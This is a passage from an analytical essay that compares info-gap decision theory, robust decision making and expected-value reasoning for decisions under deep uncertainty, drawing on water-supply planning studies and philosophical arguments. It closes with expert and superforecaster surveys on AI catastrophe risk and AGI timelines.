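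One of Sniedovich's two main complaints about the 2011 draft was its statement that neither method strictly ranks the options. He quoted Ben-Haim and several other info-gap writers, including Hall, to show that, under the theory, users should prefer the more robust option. He was right about the theory, but the draft's more modest reading is safer. Ben-Haim also says that robustness curves help people reconsider their requirements, which is close to what the draft described.

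Sniedovich's other complaint was that a local analysis made no sense for such a small problem. Four strategies and 2,662 combinations give 10,648 results, which a computer can check one by one. This is a good reason not to rely on info-gap alone when the whole range is already in a spreadsheet, but it has less force against a study meant to compare info-gap with a method that does examine the whole range. Sniedovich also asked for the formula behind the results and learned that there was none, because a computer program had generated them. He reasonably replied that the team could have published the numbers.

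The review also notes that Hall twice added an assumption about likelihood that Ben-Haim's nested sets leave out. In a 2009 paper on flood risk, Hall and a co-author assumed that values further from the estimate are less likely. In a 2010 paper, Hall and another co-author assumed that the true value tends to lie near the estimate. It is telling that an experienced user felt the need to add such an assumption.

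### Water supply

English water companies normally plan around a best estimate of future supply and demand, plus a safety margin. Info-gap seems well suited to checking such plans, and several researchers have tried it. Matrosov, Woods and Harou (2013) applied info-gap and robust decision making (RDM) to the same water-supply planning problem. Roach and colleagues report that the two methods led to different plans.

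In their info-gap analysis, Matrosov, Woods and Harou multiplied river flows by a factor for each month and moved these factors outward from their middle values in fixed steps. Roach and colleagues object that if every uncertain quantity worsens in proportion, the analyst never examines many combinations, such as normal rainfall with very high demand. This shortcut doesn't affect an info-gap calculation if lower flows and higher demand always make things worse, because a plan that succeeds at the worst corner of a set then succeeds throughout it. But it is one reason the two methods can give different results. An RDM user counts a plan's success under high demand in a wet future, while an info-gap user ignores that success if the plan has already failed in a dry one.

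Roach and colleagues compared info-gap with robust optimisation, in which a computer searches for plans that do well over a set of futures. Like RDM, robust optimisation judges plans over the full range of futures, but it leaves out most of the discussion with the people involved. The study covered the Sussex North zone in south-east England, which the Environment Agency had classed as under serious water stress. Each plan set out which new sources to build, such as a reservoir, a desalination plant or a scheme to re-use treated waste water, and when to build each one over the next 50 years.

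Roach and colleagues combined 72 river flow scenarios, based on 11 climate projections and reshuffled historical weather, with 4 demand scenarios to make 288 futures. A plan was acceptable in a given future if the risk of shortage stayed at or below its historical level. They measured risk by multiplying the share of days with a shortage by the total shortfall. A simulation of the previous 50 years had shortages on 20 of 18,263 days, with a total shortfall of 388 million litres, so the limit was 0.425.

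Robust optimisation measured a plan's robustness as the percentage of the 288 futures in which the plan was acceptable. Info-gap needed more preparation, because 50-year sequences of river flow have no natural order. Roach and colleagues ranked the flow scenarios by how much trouble each would cause the existing system, then arranged them on a grid with the demand scenarios. They started from the middle of the grid and moved outward to neighbouring futures for as long as the plan remained acceptable. The plan's info-gap robustness was the percentage of futures they reached.

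Info-gap's plans cost more than robust optimisation's at every level of robustness. Under info-gap, a company that did nothing had zero robustness, and reaching 2 per cent cost over 60 million pounds, because several demanding futures were very close to the starting point. Among plans with a robustness above 60 per cent, both methods always chose a new extraction point on the River Arun and a pipeline to refill an existing reservoir. For the largest project, info-gap regularly chose to build a big new reservoir at once, for 47.8 million pounds, while robust optimisation usually began with a waste-water scheme for 36.7 million and added smaller sources later.

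Roach and colleagues attribute the gap to what they call blocking. Suppose one future has a severe shortage early on, and another ranks as more severe because it has a larger total shortage, which comes later. A plan that adds most of its water late fails in the first future but would cope with the second. The info-gap search stops at the first future, so it never counts the plan's success in the second, whereas robust optimisation does.

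The higher cost is therefore less informative than it looks. An info-gap search can reach only futures in which the plan is acceptable, and it may miss some of them, so no plan can score higher under info-gap than under robust optimisation. If both methods choose from the same plans, the cheapest plan that scores 80 per cent under info-gap must cost at least as much as the cheapest that scores 80 per cent under robust optimisation. The info-gap plan may well work in more than 80 per cent of the futures. The study does show that how an analyst orders the scenarios can determine whether a company builds a reservoir.

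This version of info-gap also differs from Ben-Haim's, in which a single failure ends the analysis. Here the search could go around a failure if a neighbouring future was acceptable, so Ben-Haim's rule would have been at least as strict.

Moving the starting point had less effect than Sniedovich's criticism might suggest. Roach and colleagues repeated the analysis from a milder future and a harsher one, and the best plans hardly changed at high levels of robustness. Below 50 per cent robustness, the milder start led to cheaper plans. They explain that a large enough region includes all three starting points, which fits Ben-Haim's reply that a large robustness extends beyond the neighbourhood of the guess. But they warn that the starting point could matter more in a larger problem. There was also no particular reason to consider their middle future the most likely, since the 11 climate projections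 were all meant to be equally likely.

Disagreement of this kind is probably normal. *How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?* (Herman, Reed and colleagues, 2015) groups info-gap with RDM because users of both look for the futures that cause trouble before deciding how likely those futures are. Roach and colleagues report that when the paper compared robustness measures from several such methods, the measures ranked the same plans differently.

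### What RDM still assumes

RDM users don't have to choose one set of values as the centre of the analysis, the choice the regulator's two advisers would disagree about. They still have to choose the range of each uncertain quantity and how to sample it. In the climate example, the average regret over the 13 futures is 1.8 for the slow path and 1.5 for the fast one. Suppose another analyst thinks the threshold could be as high as 1,300 and adds six more futures. The averages become 1.3 and 1.7, so the slow path is now better. The info-gap figures don't change, as Sniedovich's invariance theorem implies. Unusually, this invariance looks like a strength here, because someone who wanted weaker rules could not get them by adding harmless futures to the list.

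Savage's rule is also safe from that trick, since the six new futures leave the largest regrets at 8 and 2. But anyone who can add a single future in which a policy does extremely badly can get that policy rejected, however far-fetched the future is. A group that uses RDM should therefore agree on which futures may go into the set before it sees any results. That may be almost as hard as agreeing on an estimate, though it is often easier to settle whether something is possible than to settle its exact probability.

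The choice of policies to test can also reintroduce a best guess. Bartholomew and Kwakkel (2020), in *On considering robustness in the search phase of Robust Decision Making*, note that RDM needs a list of promising policies from the start, which is hard to draw up when there are many conflicting goals. A popular extension of RDM uses a computer to search for policies that do well in one reference scenario. The policies it finds may therefore all depend on the same guess, and testing them in thousands of futures cannot reveal a better policy that was left off the list.

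Bartholomew and Kwakkel compared this extension with two alternatives on a standard test problem, in which a town must decide how much pollution to release into a shallow lake. Too much would permanently damage the lake. One alternative repeats the search in several scenarios selected because the first batch of policies did badly in them. The other searches directly for policies that are robust over a whole set of scenarios. The more the search took robustness into account, the more robust the final policies were, but the worse they did in the individual reference scenarios. Policies that the town could adjust over time were more robust, but still involved this trade-off. Bartholomew and Kwakkel regard searching in several scenarios as a practical compromise, because it gives reasonable results without too much computing.

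RDM and info-gap share their remaining assumptions. Both depend on the model that turns a policy and a set of assumptions into a result, and both usually need someone to define failure. In Sussex, the limit of 0.425 came from the assumption that customers had been content with the past 50 years. Roach and colleagues acknowledge that a stricter limit could have changed the best plans under either method. The model is the bigger problem for an AI regulator. Engineers know how a reservoir fills and empties, and can check a simulation of it against decades of records. Nobody has comparable records of how a licensing rule affects the number of serious AI accidents. Even where the science is well understood, many public bodies cannot afford to build a suitable model for RDM.

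### Tests with users

Lempert says that RDM promotes learning and consensus among the people involved. There is some experimental evidence, but not much. RDM's developers cite a 2015 study by Parker and colleagues to support the view that scenarios drawn from model runs avoid some of the bias and arbitrariness of scenarios that people write by hand. They cite a 2017 study by Gong and colleagues for the idea that people find it easier to consider unwelcome futures when nobody attaches probabilities to them. Both were laboratory studies, and other researchers have run field experiments. The developers say the method needs much more testing of this kind.

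These experiments can show whether people understood the material or chose differently after seeing it, which is useful to know about a method meant to help people deliberate, but none of them measured long-run results. To learn whether agencies that use RDM end up with fewer droughts or lower costs, researchers would have to follow similar agencies with and without RDM for decades, since many of the plans run for 50 years. The studies that compare info-gap with RDM have the same limitation, because they evaluate each plan by simulation rather than by what happened after it was adopted.

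## Philosophical arguments for choosing a robust, adequate policy

In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) think evidence about long-run results is bound to be scarce, because people who knew which methods worked over such long periods would hardly be deeply uncertain. The case for robust satisficing (seeking an adequate result over as wide a range of conditions as possible) must therefore rest mostly on argument.

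### Why aim for an adequate result?

Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, in *What Makes a Good Decision?* (2010), suggest that a seventeen-year-old choosing a college should ask which one would still be satisfactory if many of the student's guesses were wrong. The usual advice is to list everything that matters, weight each item, score every college on it and pick the highest total. But the scores are guesses, and the weights may change as the student grows up. Nobody can predict whether the student will get on with a roommate or whether the best biology professor will leave, and attaching a probability to each entry only adds more guesses. Likewise, someone who wants a million dollars at retirement should look for the investment plan that delivers it under the widest range of conditions, which may not be the plan with the highest expected return.

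Herbert Simon proposed satisficing for people who lack the time and brainpower to find the best option. Schwartz and colleagues go further, arguing that for many decisions the evidence does not support any particular probabilities, so even someone with unlimited brainpower could not work out which option is best. If so, robust satisficing is the correct standard for these decisions and not merely a shortcut. They admit that the boundary between these decisions and those with well-supported probabilities is vague. Even a throw of dice becomes hard to predict if one worries about bumps on the table, and an expert on baseball statistics can give a more meaningful forecast of the World Series than a ten-year-old can.

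They also point out that several colleges may look about equally good on any forecast but differ a lot in how good they would be if things went wrong. Choosing the robust one then means giving up nothing, so even a committed maximiser could agree to it.

Ben-Haim builds on the argument that nobody can predict future discoveries or how people will respond to them. Adding probabilities to a model doesn't solve the problem, because the probabilities are quite likely to be wrong too, especially for the rare events that matter most. If a model may be "grievously wrong", the policy with the best predicted result may do badly.

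This is a good reason to distrust precise forecasts about AI, but an info-gap analyst needs a model too. Suppose a discovery leads to a new kind of AI system that takes twice as long to test. The testing institute's plan B can then handle 20 releases instead of 40. Since 20 is the number expected, the plan has no margin for error, and its robustness falls from 1.0 to zero. The analyst allowed for errors in the number of releases but not in the institute's capacity, and robust satisficing protects only against the kinds of error the analyst included.

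A defender of maximising could add robustness to the things worth having and maximise the total. Schwartz and colleagues answer that confidence in an outcome is not itself an outcome: "you can deposit cash in the bank, but not confidence". They add that the new total would still depend on estimates that may be wrong, so the user should choose the option that tolerates the largest errors while still giving an adequate total. But the info-gap analyst's scale of errors is also an estimate, and someone could demand a check on that too. Schwartz and colleagues stop after one round of checking, because at some point people have to judge what they know and what they don't. That is sensible, but someone who settles on a probability distribution can give the same reason.

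### The innovation dilemma

Ben-Haim thinks many public decisions resemble the switch example, where an engineer had to choose between a familiar design and a more promising but less certain one. A new vaccination programme may have unknown side effects, and genetically engineered seeds may raise yields but do unexpected damage. Someone who picks whichever option has the best predicted result will always pick the innovation.

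As with the switch, the right choice depends on what the decision maker needs. Ben-Haim thinks no general maxim such as "always try to improve" can replace judgment about those needs.

The argument is more exact in the special case where an agency knows for certain what its present inspection system will achieve. If that is enough, keeping the system is sure to succeed. Otherwise, keeping it is sure to fail, so the innovation is at least as likely to succeed. Either way, the agency can pick an option at least as likely to succeed as the other without knowing any probabilities.

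This reasoning ignores how badly an innovation could fail. An agency whose present system falls slightly short might replace it with one that risks a disaster, since both count as failures. The reasoning also depends heavily on the requirement. Ben-Haim describes the owner of a firm who at first wants it to last as long as possible, then decides that another 40 years would be enough, or perhaps just getting through the current crisis. Each aim could lead to a different decision about the same innovation. A regulator can defend its choice more easily when the law sets the requirement, such as a failure probability below one in a million per year. If the law leaves the requirement open, supporters of an innovation can argue for a demanding one and opponents for a modest one. That may still be an improvement, because the public can more easily debate how much safety it needs than how reliable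 an untried system is.

### When the more robust option is more likely to succeed

Ben-Haim's proxy theorems extend the reasoning about the inspection system to less certain cases. *Robust satisficing and the probability of survival* (Ben-Haim, 2014) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for robustness to serve as a proxy for the probability of success, and *When is Non-Probabilistic Robustness a Good Probabilistic Bet?* (Ben-Haim, 2016) explains these conditions with examples.

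The theorems require that the loss depend on a single uncertain number u and never fall as u rises. (They work equally well if the loss never rises.) Each option q then has a breaking point k(q), the largest u at which its loss is still acceptable. Let F(x | q) be the probability that u is no more than x if the agency chooses q, and let m(α, q) be the largest value in the set for q at horizon α. Options 1 and 2 meet Ben-Haim's condition, which he calls coherence, if one of them, say option 1, satisfies both of these:

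1. F(k(q₁) | q₁) > F(k(q₂) | q₂)
2. k(q₁) − m(α, q₁) > k(q₂) − m(α, q₂), both when α is the robustness of option 1 and when it is the robustness of option 2.

If the sets also grow without jumps, robustness and probability of success rank the two options the same way if and only if coherence holds.

The theorem is less informative than it looks because coherence comes very close to assuming its conclusion, that the rankings by robustness and by chance of success agree. F(k(q) | q) is the chance that option q succeeds, so line 1 means that option 1 is more likely to succeed. At an option's own robustness, the top of its set just reaches its breaking point, so the difference in line 2 is zero. Line 2 therefore amounts to option 1 being more robust. The theorem is useful only if something else guarantees coherence.

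In the simplest case, the choice of option affects neither the probabilities of u nor the analyst's sets. The option with the higher breaking point is then more robust and guaranteed to be at least as likely to succeed. *Robust-Satisficing Behavior* (2020), Ben-Haim's lecture notes, applies this idea to a central bank that is unsure how much weight to give each of two economic models. The AI regulator could do the same with the two advisers' models. Let w be the weight that the more pessimistic model deserves, from 0 to 1. If light rules keep losses acceptable up to w = 0.5 and moderate rules do so up to w = 0.7, moderate rules succeed whenever light rules do, so they are at least as likely to succeed.

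But suppose the alternative is strict rules, which are wasteful if the danger is small. Let the loss be 1 + 10w under light rules and 7 − 5w under strict rules, and let the highest acceptable loss be 6. Light rules are acceptable when w is at most 0.5, and strict rules when w is at least 0.2. If the estimate of w is 0.3, light rules have a robustness of 0.67 and strict rules 0.33, so info-gap ranks light rules first. Yet if all values of w are equally likely, light rules have a 50 per cent chance of success and strict rules 80 per cent. The theorem does not apply because light rules fail when w is too high and strict rules fail when it is too low. Disputes over regulation often have this structure, since each side's policy does badly if the other side is right about the danger.

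One corollary in the lecture notes is that, for a single uncertain number, robustness is a proxy for the probability of success whatever the loss function. This is false, because the light and strict rules meet the corollary's conditions but contradict it. Ben-Haim's paper avoids the mistake by requiring the loss to move in only one direction as the number increases.

The chosen option may also affect the uncertain number itself, as when spending on safety reduces a hazard. In an example adapted from two of Ben-Haim's, the hazard u follows an exponential distribution, in which small values are the most common. The average hazard is 1/e, where e is the effort spent on safety. The loss is u/√e, and the limit is 1.

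| | Effort of 1 | Effort of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an acceptable loss | 63% | 94% |
| Robustness, if the sets run from 0 to α/e | 1 | 2.83 |
| Robustness, if the sets run from 0 to αe | 1 | 0.71 |

In the middle row, the analyst assumes that more effort narrows the range of possible hazards. That assumption is correct in this example, so the more robust option is also more likely to succeed, even if the analyst knows nothing else about the distribution. In the bottom row, the analyst assumes that more effort makes the hazard less predictable, and an analyst using info-gap then picks the worse option.

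Coherence also holds if the results of all the options have distributions of the same shape after adjusting for their averages and spreads, even if the analyst doesn't know the shape. Suppose a result must be at least 4. Option A has an average of 6 and a spread of 1, so its robustness is 2. Option B has an average of 8 and a spread of 4, so its robustness is 1. If the shape is a bell curve, A has a 98 per cent chance of success and B has an 84 per cent chance. But the analyst needs the true averages and spreads, and people turn to info-gap because they fear errors in those estimates. If A's average is really 4.5, its chance of success is only 69 per cent, and B is more likely to succeed.

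A regulator can check part of this without knowing any probabilities, because the model of outcomes should show whether every policy gets worse as the uncertain quantity rises. Ben-Haim notes that analysts can often combine several uncertain quantities into one number, such as the total return on a portfolio. But the distribution of that number usually depends on the option chosen, so the analyst still needs coherence.

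Nobody can check coherence directly, because it is a relation between the analyst's sets and an unknown distribution. Ben-Haim answers that animals and firms using coherent sets survive competition more often, so trial and error leads them to such sets even if they do not know it. This is plausible for a bird that looks for food every day, but an AI regulator makes few comparable decisions, and repeated disasters would be too harmful a way to learn. Ben-Haim accepts that the conditions "need not obtain in practice". If all the policies fail in the same direction and none of them changes the odds of the uncertain quantity, a regulator can safely claim that a more robust policy is more likely to succeed. Many AI rules would change those odds, for example by discouraging some companies from releasing models at all.

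### The case for a single best guess

The philosopher John Broome grants that the evidence on climate change does not settle every probability, but still advises governments to make their best guess at the probabilities and maximise expected value. Mogensen and Thorstad quote Broome's 2012 book: "Stick with expected value theory, since it is very well founded".

The advice to make a best guess at the probabilities is better than its critics sometimes suggest. The guess can cover a wide range of futures, not only the most likely one, and an unlikely disaster counts in proportion to its size. A regulator can account for disagreement between experts by giving each expert a weight. The method also uses the size of a failure, which info-gap users ignore unless they set several requirements.

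Broome's approach can also make a dispute much simpler. Suppose strict rules cost 4 units and prevent a certain kind of accident, while light rules cost nothing but leave a risk of losing 200 units. Strict rules have the lower expected loss if the probability of an accident is above 2 per cent. The regulator's advisers give two estimates of that probability, 0.1 per cent and 5 per cent, so strict rules are better if the higher estimate deserves more than about 39 per cent of the weight. A regulator who refuses to choose a weight still has to choose between the policies, and Broome could fairly say that it is better to choose the weight openly.

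Mogensen and Thorstad object that the best policy under one guess at the probabilities may be poor, or even catastrophic, under others that fit the evidence equally well. In the example, a regulator chooses light rules if she gives the higher estimate a weight of 38 per cent and strict rules if she gives it 40 per cent, and no evidence could justify such a fine distinction. Broome could reply that the choice hardly matters, because the two policies have almost the same expected loss at either weight. But if the higher estimate is right, light rules have an expected loss of 10, against 4 for strict rules. The two sides mainly disagree about whether that difference should worry the regulator.

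Sprenger (2012), in *Environmental Risk Analysis*, discusses a case in which the policy with the highest expected utility failed. In the 1980s, conservationists compared ways to save the Sumatran rhino. In a simplified version of their figures, captive breeding has an expected utility of 0.16 and a new reserve has 0.09. Captive breeding scores very well against poaching but badly against chance misfortunes in a small population, which were the most likely hazard. The authorities adopted captive breeding, with disastrous results. In 2005 a team that included Ben-Haim and Burgman repeated the analysis with info-gap and found that captive breeding ranked first only if the estimates were fairly accurate, while a new reserve was more robust to larger errors.

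Sprenger concludes that info-gap improved on a naive calculation of expected utility. But one failure is weak evidence, because nobody knows how the rhinos would have fared in a new reserve. Sprenger also shares the critics' concern about relying on the first estimate. In an earlier draft, which Sniedovich quotes in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*, Sprenger raises the choice of distance measure too.

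Sprenger recommends info-gap-style robustness mainly for cases with one reasonable model whose parameters are uncertain. If there are several rival models, Sprenger looks for conclusions that hold in most of them. In structurally different climate models, for example, doubling carbon dioxide was very unlikely to cause less than 1.5°C of warming. An AI regulator whose advisers use different models should probably look for such shared conclusions before applying info-gap analysis to either adviser's estimate.

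### How much say should one distribution have?

Mogensen and Thorstad do not think that imprecise probability solves the problem, at least with the usual decision rules. They borrow the idea of a "credal committee", whose members are all the probability distributions that fit the evidence. Under E-admissibility, a policy is permissible if it has the highest expected value under at least one member. In an imprecise-probability version of Robalino and Lempert's climate study, this rule would probably permit the tax, the subsidy and the combination of the two. Maximality permits at least as much. Gamma-minimax compares policies only by their lowest expected values across the committee. A rule named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz uses a weighted average of each policy's highest and lowest expected values and ignores those in between.

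Suppose a committee has eleven members. Policy X has an expected loss of 10 according to the two most extreme members and 2 according to the other nine. Policy Y has an expected loss of 9.9 according to all eleven. Gamma-minimax selects Y because its highest expected loss is 9.9, compared with 10 for X. If an expected loss of up to 5 is acceptable, nine members find X acceptable and none accepts Y, so a robust satisficer who counts members selects X. Most people would surely choose X too.

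Mogensen and Thorstad examine RDM and set info-gap aside, and this argument does not favour info-gap. Troffaes and Gosling proved that, under fairly mild conditions, info-gap selects the same options as gamma-minimax. An info-gap user considers the members in order of their distance from the nominal estimate ũ and stops at the first one who finds the policy unacceptable. A single member close to ũ can therefore defeat a policy that nearly all the others support. The user could reply that members close to ũ should count for more, but would then need a reason to trust ũ.

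### Does a "wide range" conceal a probability?

RDM users look for policies that do well in more futures, or under more distributions, than the alternatives. Mogensen and Thorstad ask what "more" means here. There are infinitely many probabilities between one in a thousand and one in twenty, so an analyst can't count those at which a policy works. The analyst has to measure how much of the range they cover, and treating equal lengths as equal amounts looks very much like assuming that all the values are equally likely. RDM's developers cite a rule from the 1960s by Martin Starr, who explicitly gave equal weight to every possible distribution and chose the option that was best under the largest share of them.

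If these weights are probabilities, the user has a single best guess after all. The statistician Leonard Savage pointed out that someone who assigns probabilities to probabilities can average them:

Pr(accident) = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂

Weighting the two advisers' estimates equally again gives about 2.6 per cent. The regulator could then follow Broome's advice and would not need a special rule.

Mogensen and Thorstad reply that the weights are probabilities only if exactly one distribution in the set is correct. Many philosophers who defend imprecise probability deny that exactly one is. They think that when the evidence is incomplete, a rational person's beliefs should be equally incomplete, and only the whole set can represent them. On this view, the weight of part of the set is like the share of a committee that supports a plan. If 60 per cent of the members support it, that doesn't imply a 60 per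 cent chance that they are right.

Mogensen and Thorstad are not sure how many people this reply will convince. RDM researchers often describe probabilities as unknown, which suggests that correct probabilities exist. Most RDM studies also count futures instead of probability distributions. Exactly one future will happen, so the reply doesn't work for those studies, and Mogensen and Thorstad find the objection much harder to answer there.

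Info-gap users avoid this form of the objection because they measure the distance from ũ to the nearest failure and don't need to know how much of the range a policy covers. Schwartz and colleagues illustrate this by comparing two colleges without using probabilities. Suppose Brown has three biologists in a student's field and Swarthmore has one. Brown is the more robust choice because more biologists can leave before the student has nobody to study with.

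But a student needs some idea of the probabilities to have a reason to act on it. Suppose that each of Brown's biologists is close to retirement and has a 70 per cent chance of leaving, independently of the others, while Swarthmore's has just arrived and has a 10 per cent chance. The chance that all three leave Brown is 0.7³, or 34 per cent, so the more robust choice is over three times as likely to fail. The student needs only some grounds for thinking that Brown is no more likely to lose three biologists than Swarthmore is to lose one, not a full probability distribution.

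A regulator needs the same sort of comparison, which is easy if one policy works wherever the other does. If light rules fail when the danger is high and strict rules fail when it is low, the regulator has to judge whether high or low danger is more likely, and the advisers disagree about that. The reply that no distribution is the correct one doesn't help an info-gap user much, because the analysis is meant to find out how far the truth can be from ũ.

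### Why not look for the best?

Robustness can be combined with maximising. Starr's rule, for example, favours the policy that is best under the largest share of distributions. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore ask why RDM's developers recommend satisficing. Simon's satisficers examine options one at a time and stop when they find a good enough one, whereas RDM analysts compare all their policies. Mogensen and Thorstad also want to avoid the philosopher Michael Slote's view that people may knowingly choose a good option when they could have a better one without giving anything up. They suggest using robust satisficing to draw up a shortlist and then removing any policy that another one beats in every respect.

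Their main argument for satisficing comes from the theory of voting. Starr's rule is like an ordinary election in which each voter names one favourite. Robust satisficing is like approval voting, in which voters approve every candidate they find acceptable. Suppose 60 per cent of voters prefer a combined carbon tax and subsidy, and 40 per cent prefer a tax alone. The combination wins an ordinary election. But if the ballot lists two versions of the combination, with a larger and a smaller subsidy, its supporters may split evenly between them, and the tax would win with 40 per cent. Under approval voting, most people who approve one version would approve the other, so listing two versions would not hurt the combination. This matters because analysts can divide any policy into as many versions as they like.

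Approval voting has this advantage only if the standard for approval stays fixed. The relevant condition, described by the economist Amartya Sen, is that a winning option should still win if someone removes a losing one. RDM analysts often violate this condition by calling a policy acceptable when its regret is small. Regret depends on the best policy available, so a new option can make an old one unacceptable. Mogensen and Thorstad recommend a fixed standard instead.

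Info-gap measures each policy's robustness against a critical requirement that the user sets, so adding a policy to the list cannot change the robustness of the others. Info-gap therefore meets Sen's condition. But expected value meets it too, because an analyst works out each policy's expected value separately. The argument gives the regulator a reason to avoid Starr's rule and rules based on regret, but no reason to prefer info-gap to Broome's expected-value method.

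Sniedovich objects that the contrast between satisficing and optimising has no merit, since anyone can rewrite one as the other. If an adequate result scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a satisficer is maximising the score. He is right about the mathematics, but whether these scores are appropriate depends on the regulator's values. They suit a regulator who finds all results within the limit about equally acceptable and all results beyond it about equally intolerable. Such a regulator would maximise expected value by choosing the policy most likely to stay within the limit. For anyone else, the scores leave out important differences between results on the same side of the limit.

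Catastrophes probably come closest to justifying such scores. Mogensen and Thorstad note that a runaway greenhouse effect that made the Earth uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it and every policy therefore had zero regret. They mention AI among the risks to humanity's survival. A fixed limit makes more sense than regret for a regulator whose main aim is to prevent a disaster on that scale.

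Mogensen and Thorstad admit that approval voting may not be the best way to run the committee, because other voting methods need no standard of adequacy. Each member could instead score every policy by its expected result, and the regulator could add up the scores. With equal weights, this selects the policy that maximises expected value under the average of the members' probabilities, as Broome would recommend.

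## Surveys and forecasts: how far AI risk estimates disagree

Mogensen and Thorstad imagine a committee of probability distributions, but a regulator can look up real forecasts about AI. Using info-gap requires turning those forecasts into one nominal estimate. This is reasonable if the forecasters broadly agree about the future and differ over details, but harder to defend if they have different theories of how AI will develop, because a number halfway between two theories' estimates may follow from neither theory.

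### A panel of experts in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in the AI industry, a group it calls the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-range predictions. Its *Wave 2* (2025) received responses from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

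In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely AI was to cause a global catastrophe, defined as one that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median answers for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) adds the medians with no scenario assumed.

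| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | No scenario assumed | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

The middle column is already a kind of average. Suppose one expert gives the table's 2050 figures, with a risk of 1 per cent if progress is slow, 5 per cent if it is rapid and 2 per cent overall, and thinks only those two scenarios are possible. The overall figure then implies a one-in-four chance of rapid progress, since 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 5 = 2. (A panel's medians need not fit this equation, and progress could also be moderate.) This expert doesn't believe the risk is 2 per cent in either scenario, and expects to know by 2030 which one came true.

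The forecasts also vary widely around the medians. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the project's founding paper, about half of this variation is between experts and half is within each expert's own range. A regulator who knew which expert to trust would therefore still face much of the uncertainty. On some questions the experts hardly agree. In 2025 the institute asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040. The most doubtful tenth of experts gave 10 per cent or less, and the most confident tenth gave 95 per cent or more.

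Asking AI models instead of people doesn't remove the disagreement. In September 2026 the institute began publishing forecasts from four leading models. Their median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 was 6 per cent, three times the experts' figure, and the individual models ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 per cent.

Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in another recent survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This is weak evidence about the probability of disaster, because someone who puts it at 2 per cent and someone who puts it at 50 per cent could both want to slow down. But it suggests that people can sometimes agree on a policy without agreeing on an estimate, which is what RDM's developers hope for.

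### Camps that did not converge

In the autumn of 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Half of them put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power at 5 per cent or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. But a survey like this can't show whether respondents would still disagree after hearing each other's reasons.

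The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in 2022 with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked through four stages between June and October, with incentives to predict accurately and to argue persuasively. At the end, the median superforecaster gave a 2.13 per cent chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 12 per cent. For extinction, the figures were 0.38 and 3 per cent, an eightfold gap that months of argument had barely narrowed.

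The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI risk. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the "concerned" group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the "skeptical" group put it at 0.12 per cent. The two groups looked for questions about events before 2030 whose answers would change their minds. They expected the best question they found to close only about 5 per cent of the gap, or one percentage point. A regulator who waits a few years for more evidence will therefore probably still face this disagreement. The groups were much closer on the chance of AI severely harming humanity within the next thousand years, which the sceptics put at 30 per cent and the concerned group at 40 per cent. Much of their disagreement is therefore about the timing and kind of harm.

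The institute chose these 22 people for their disagreement, so they can't show how common each view is. The wide spread within LEAP suggests that many experts hold views in between. The camps also no longer match people's professions very well. In 2026 the median superforecaster gave a 70 per cent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do 100 billion dollars of damage. The median expert gave 62 per cent and the median member of the public 35 per cent.

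### A dispute about how AI will speed up

Disagreement about the pace of AI progress underlies many of the risk estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a LEAP survey on artificial general intelligence (AGI). The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90 per cent of professionals on nearly all the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the median expert put the chance of it happening by 2039 at 25 per cent, by 2050 at 50 per cent and by 2065 at 75 per cent.

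Some prominent forecasters expect bigger changes much sooner. In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel hosted a discussion between Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

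Erdil traced the difference to one idea, the software-only singularity. Even if the supply of chips and real-world data stays roughly fixed, better AI could find more efficient ways to use them, which would produce still better AI. If this loop runs for long enough, researchers might get ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence supports only a 10 to 20 per cent probability of a software-only singularity in the next three years. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI companies will fully automate their research in 2027, and expects progress to accelerate a lot once they do.

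Earlier that month, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel 2026), the podcaster had moved from expecting superintelligence in "at least the better part of a decade" to expecting AI as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, in large part because of AI's sudden success in mathematics. Patel argues that AI research rewards the same mix of persistence and wide knowledge as mathematics does, and that companies care whether a new training recipe works, not whether it comes with a new theory. Patel also quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's objection that there is little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields, and replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. These points can both be true, and people's forecasts will still differ greatly depending on how much they think AI research relies on asking new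 questions.

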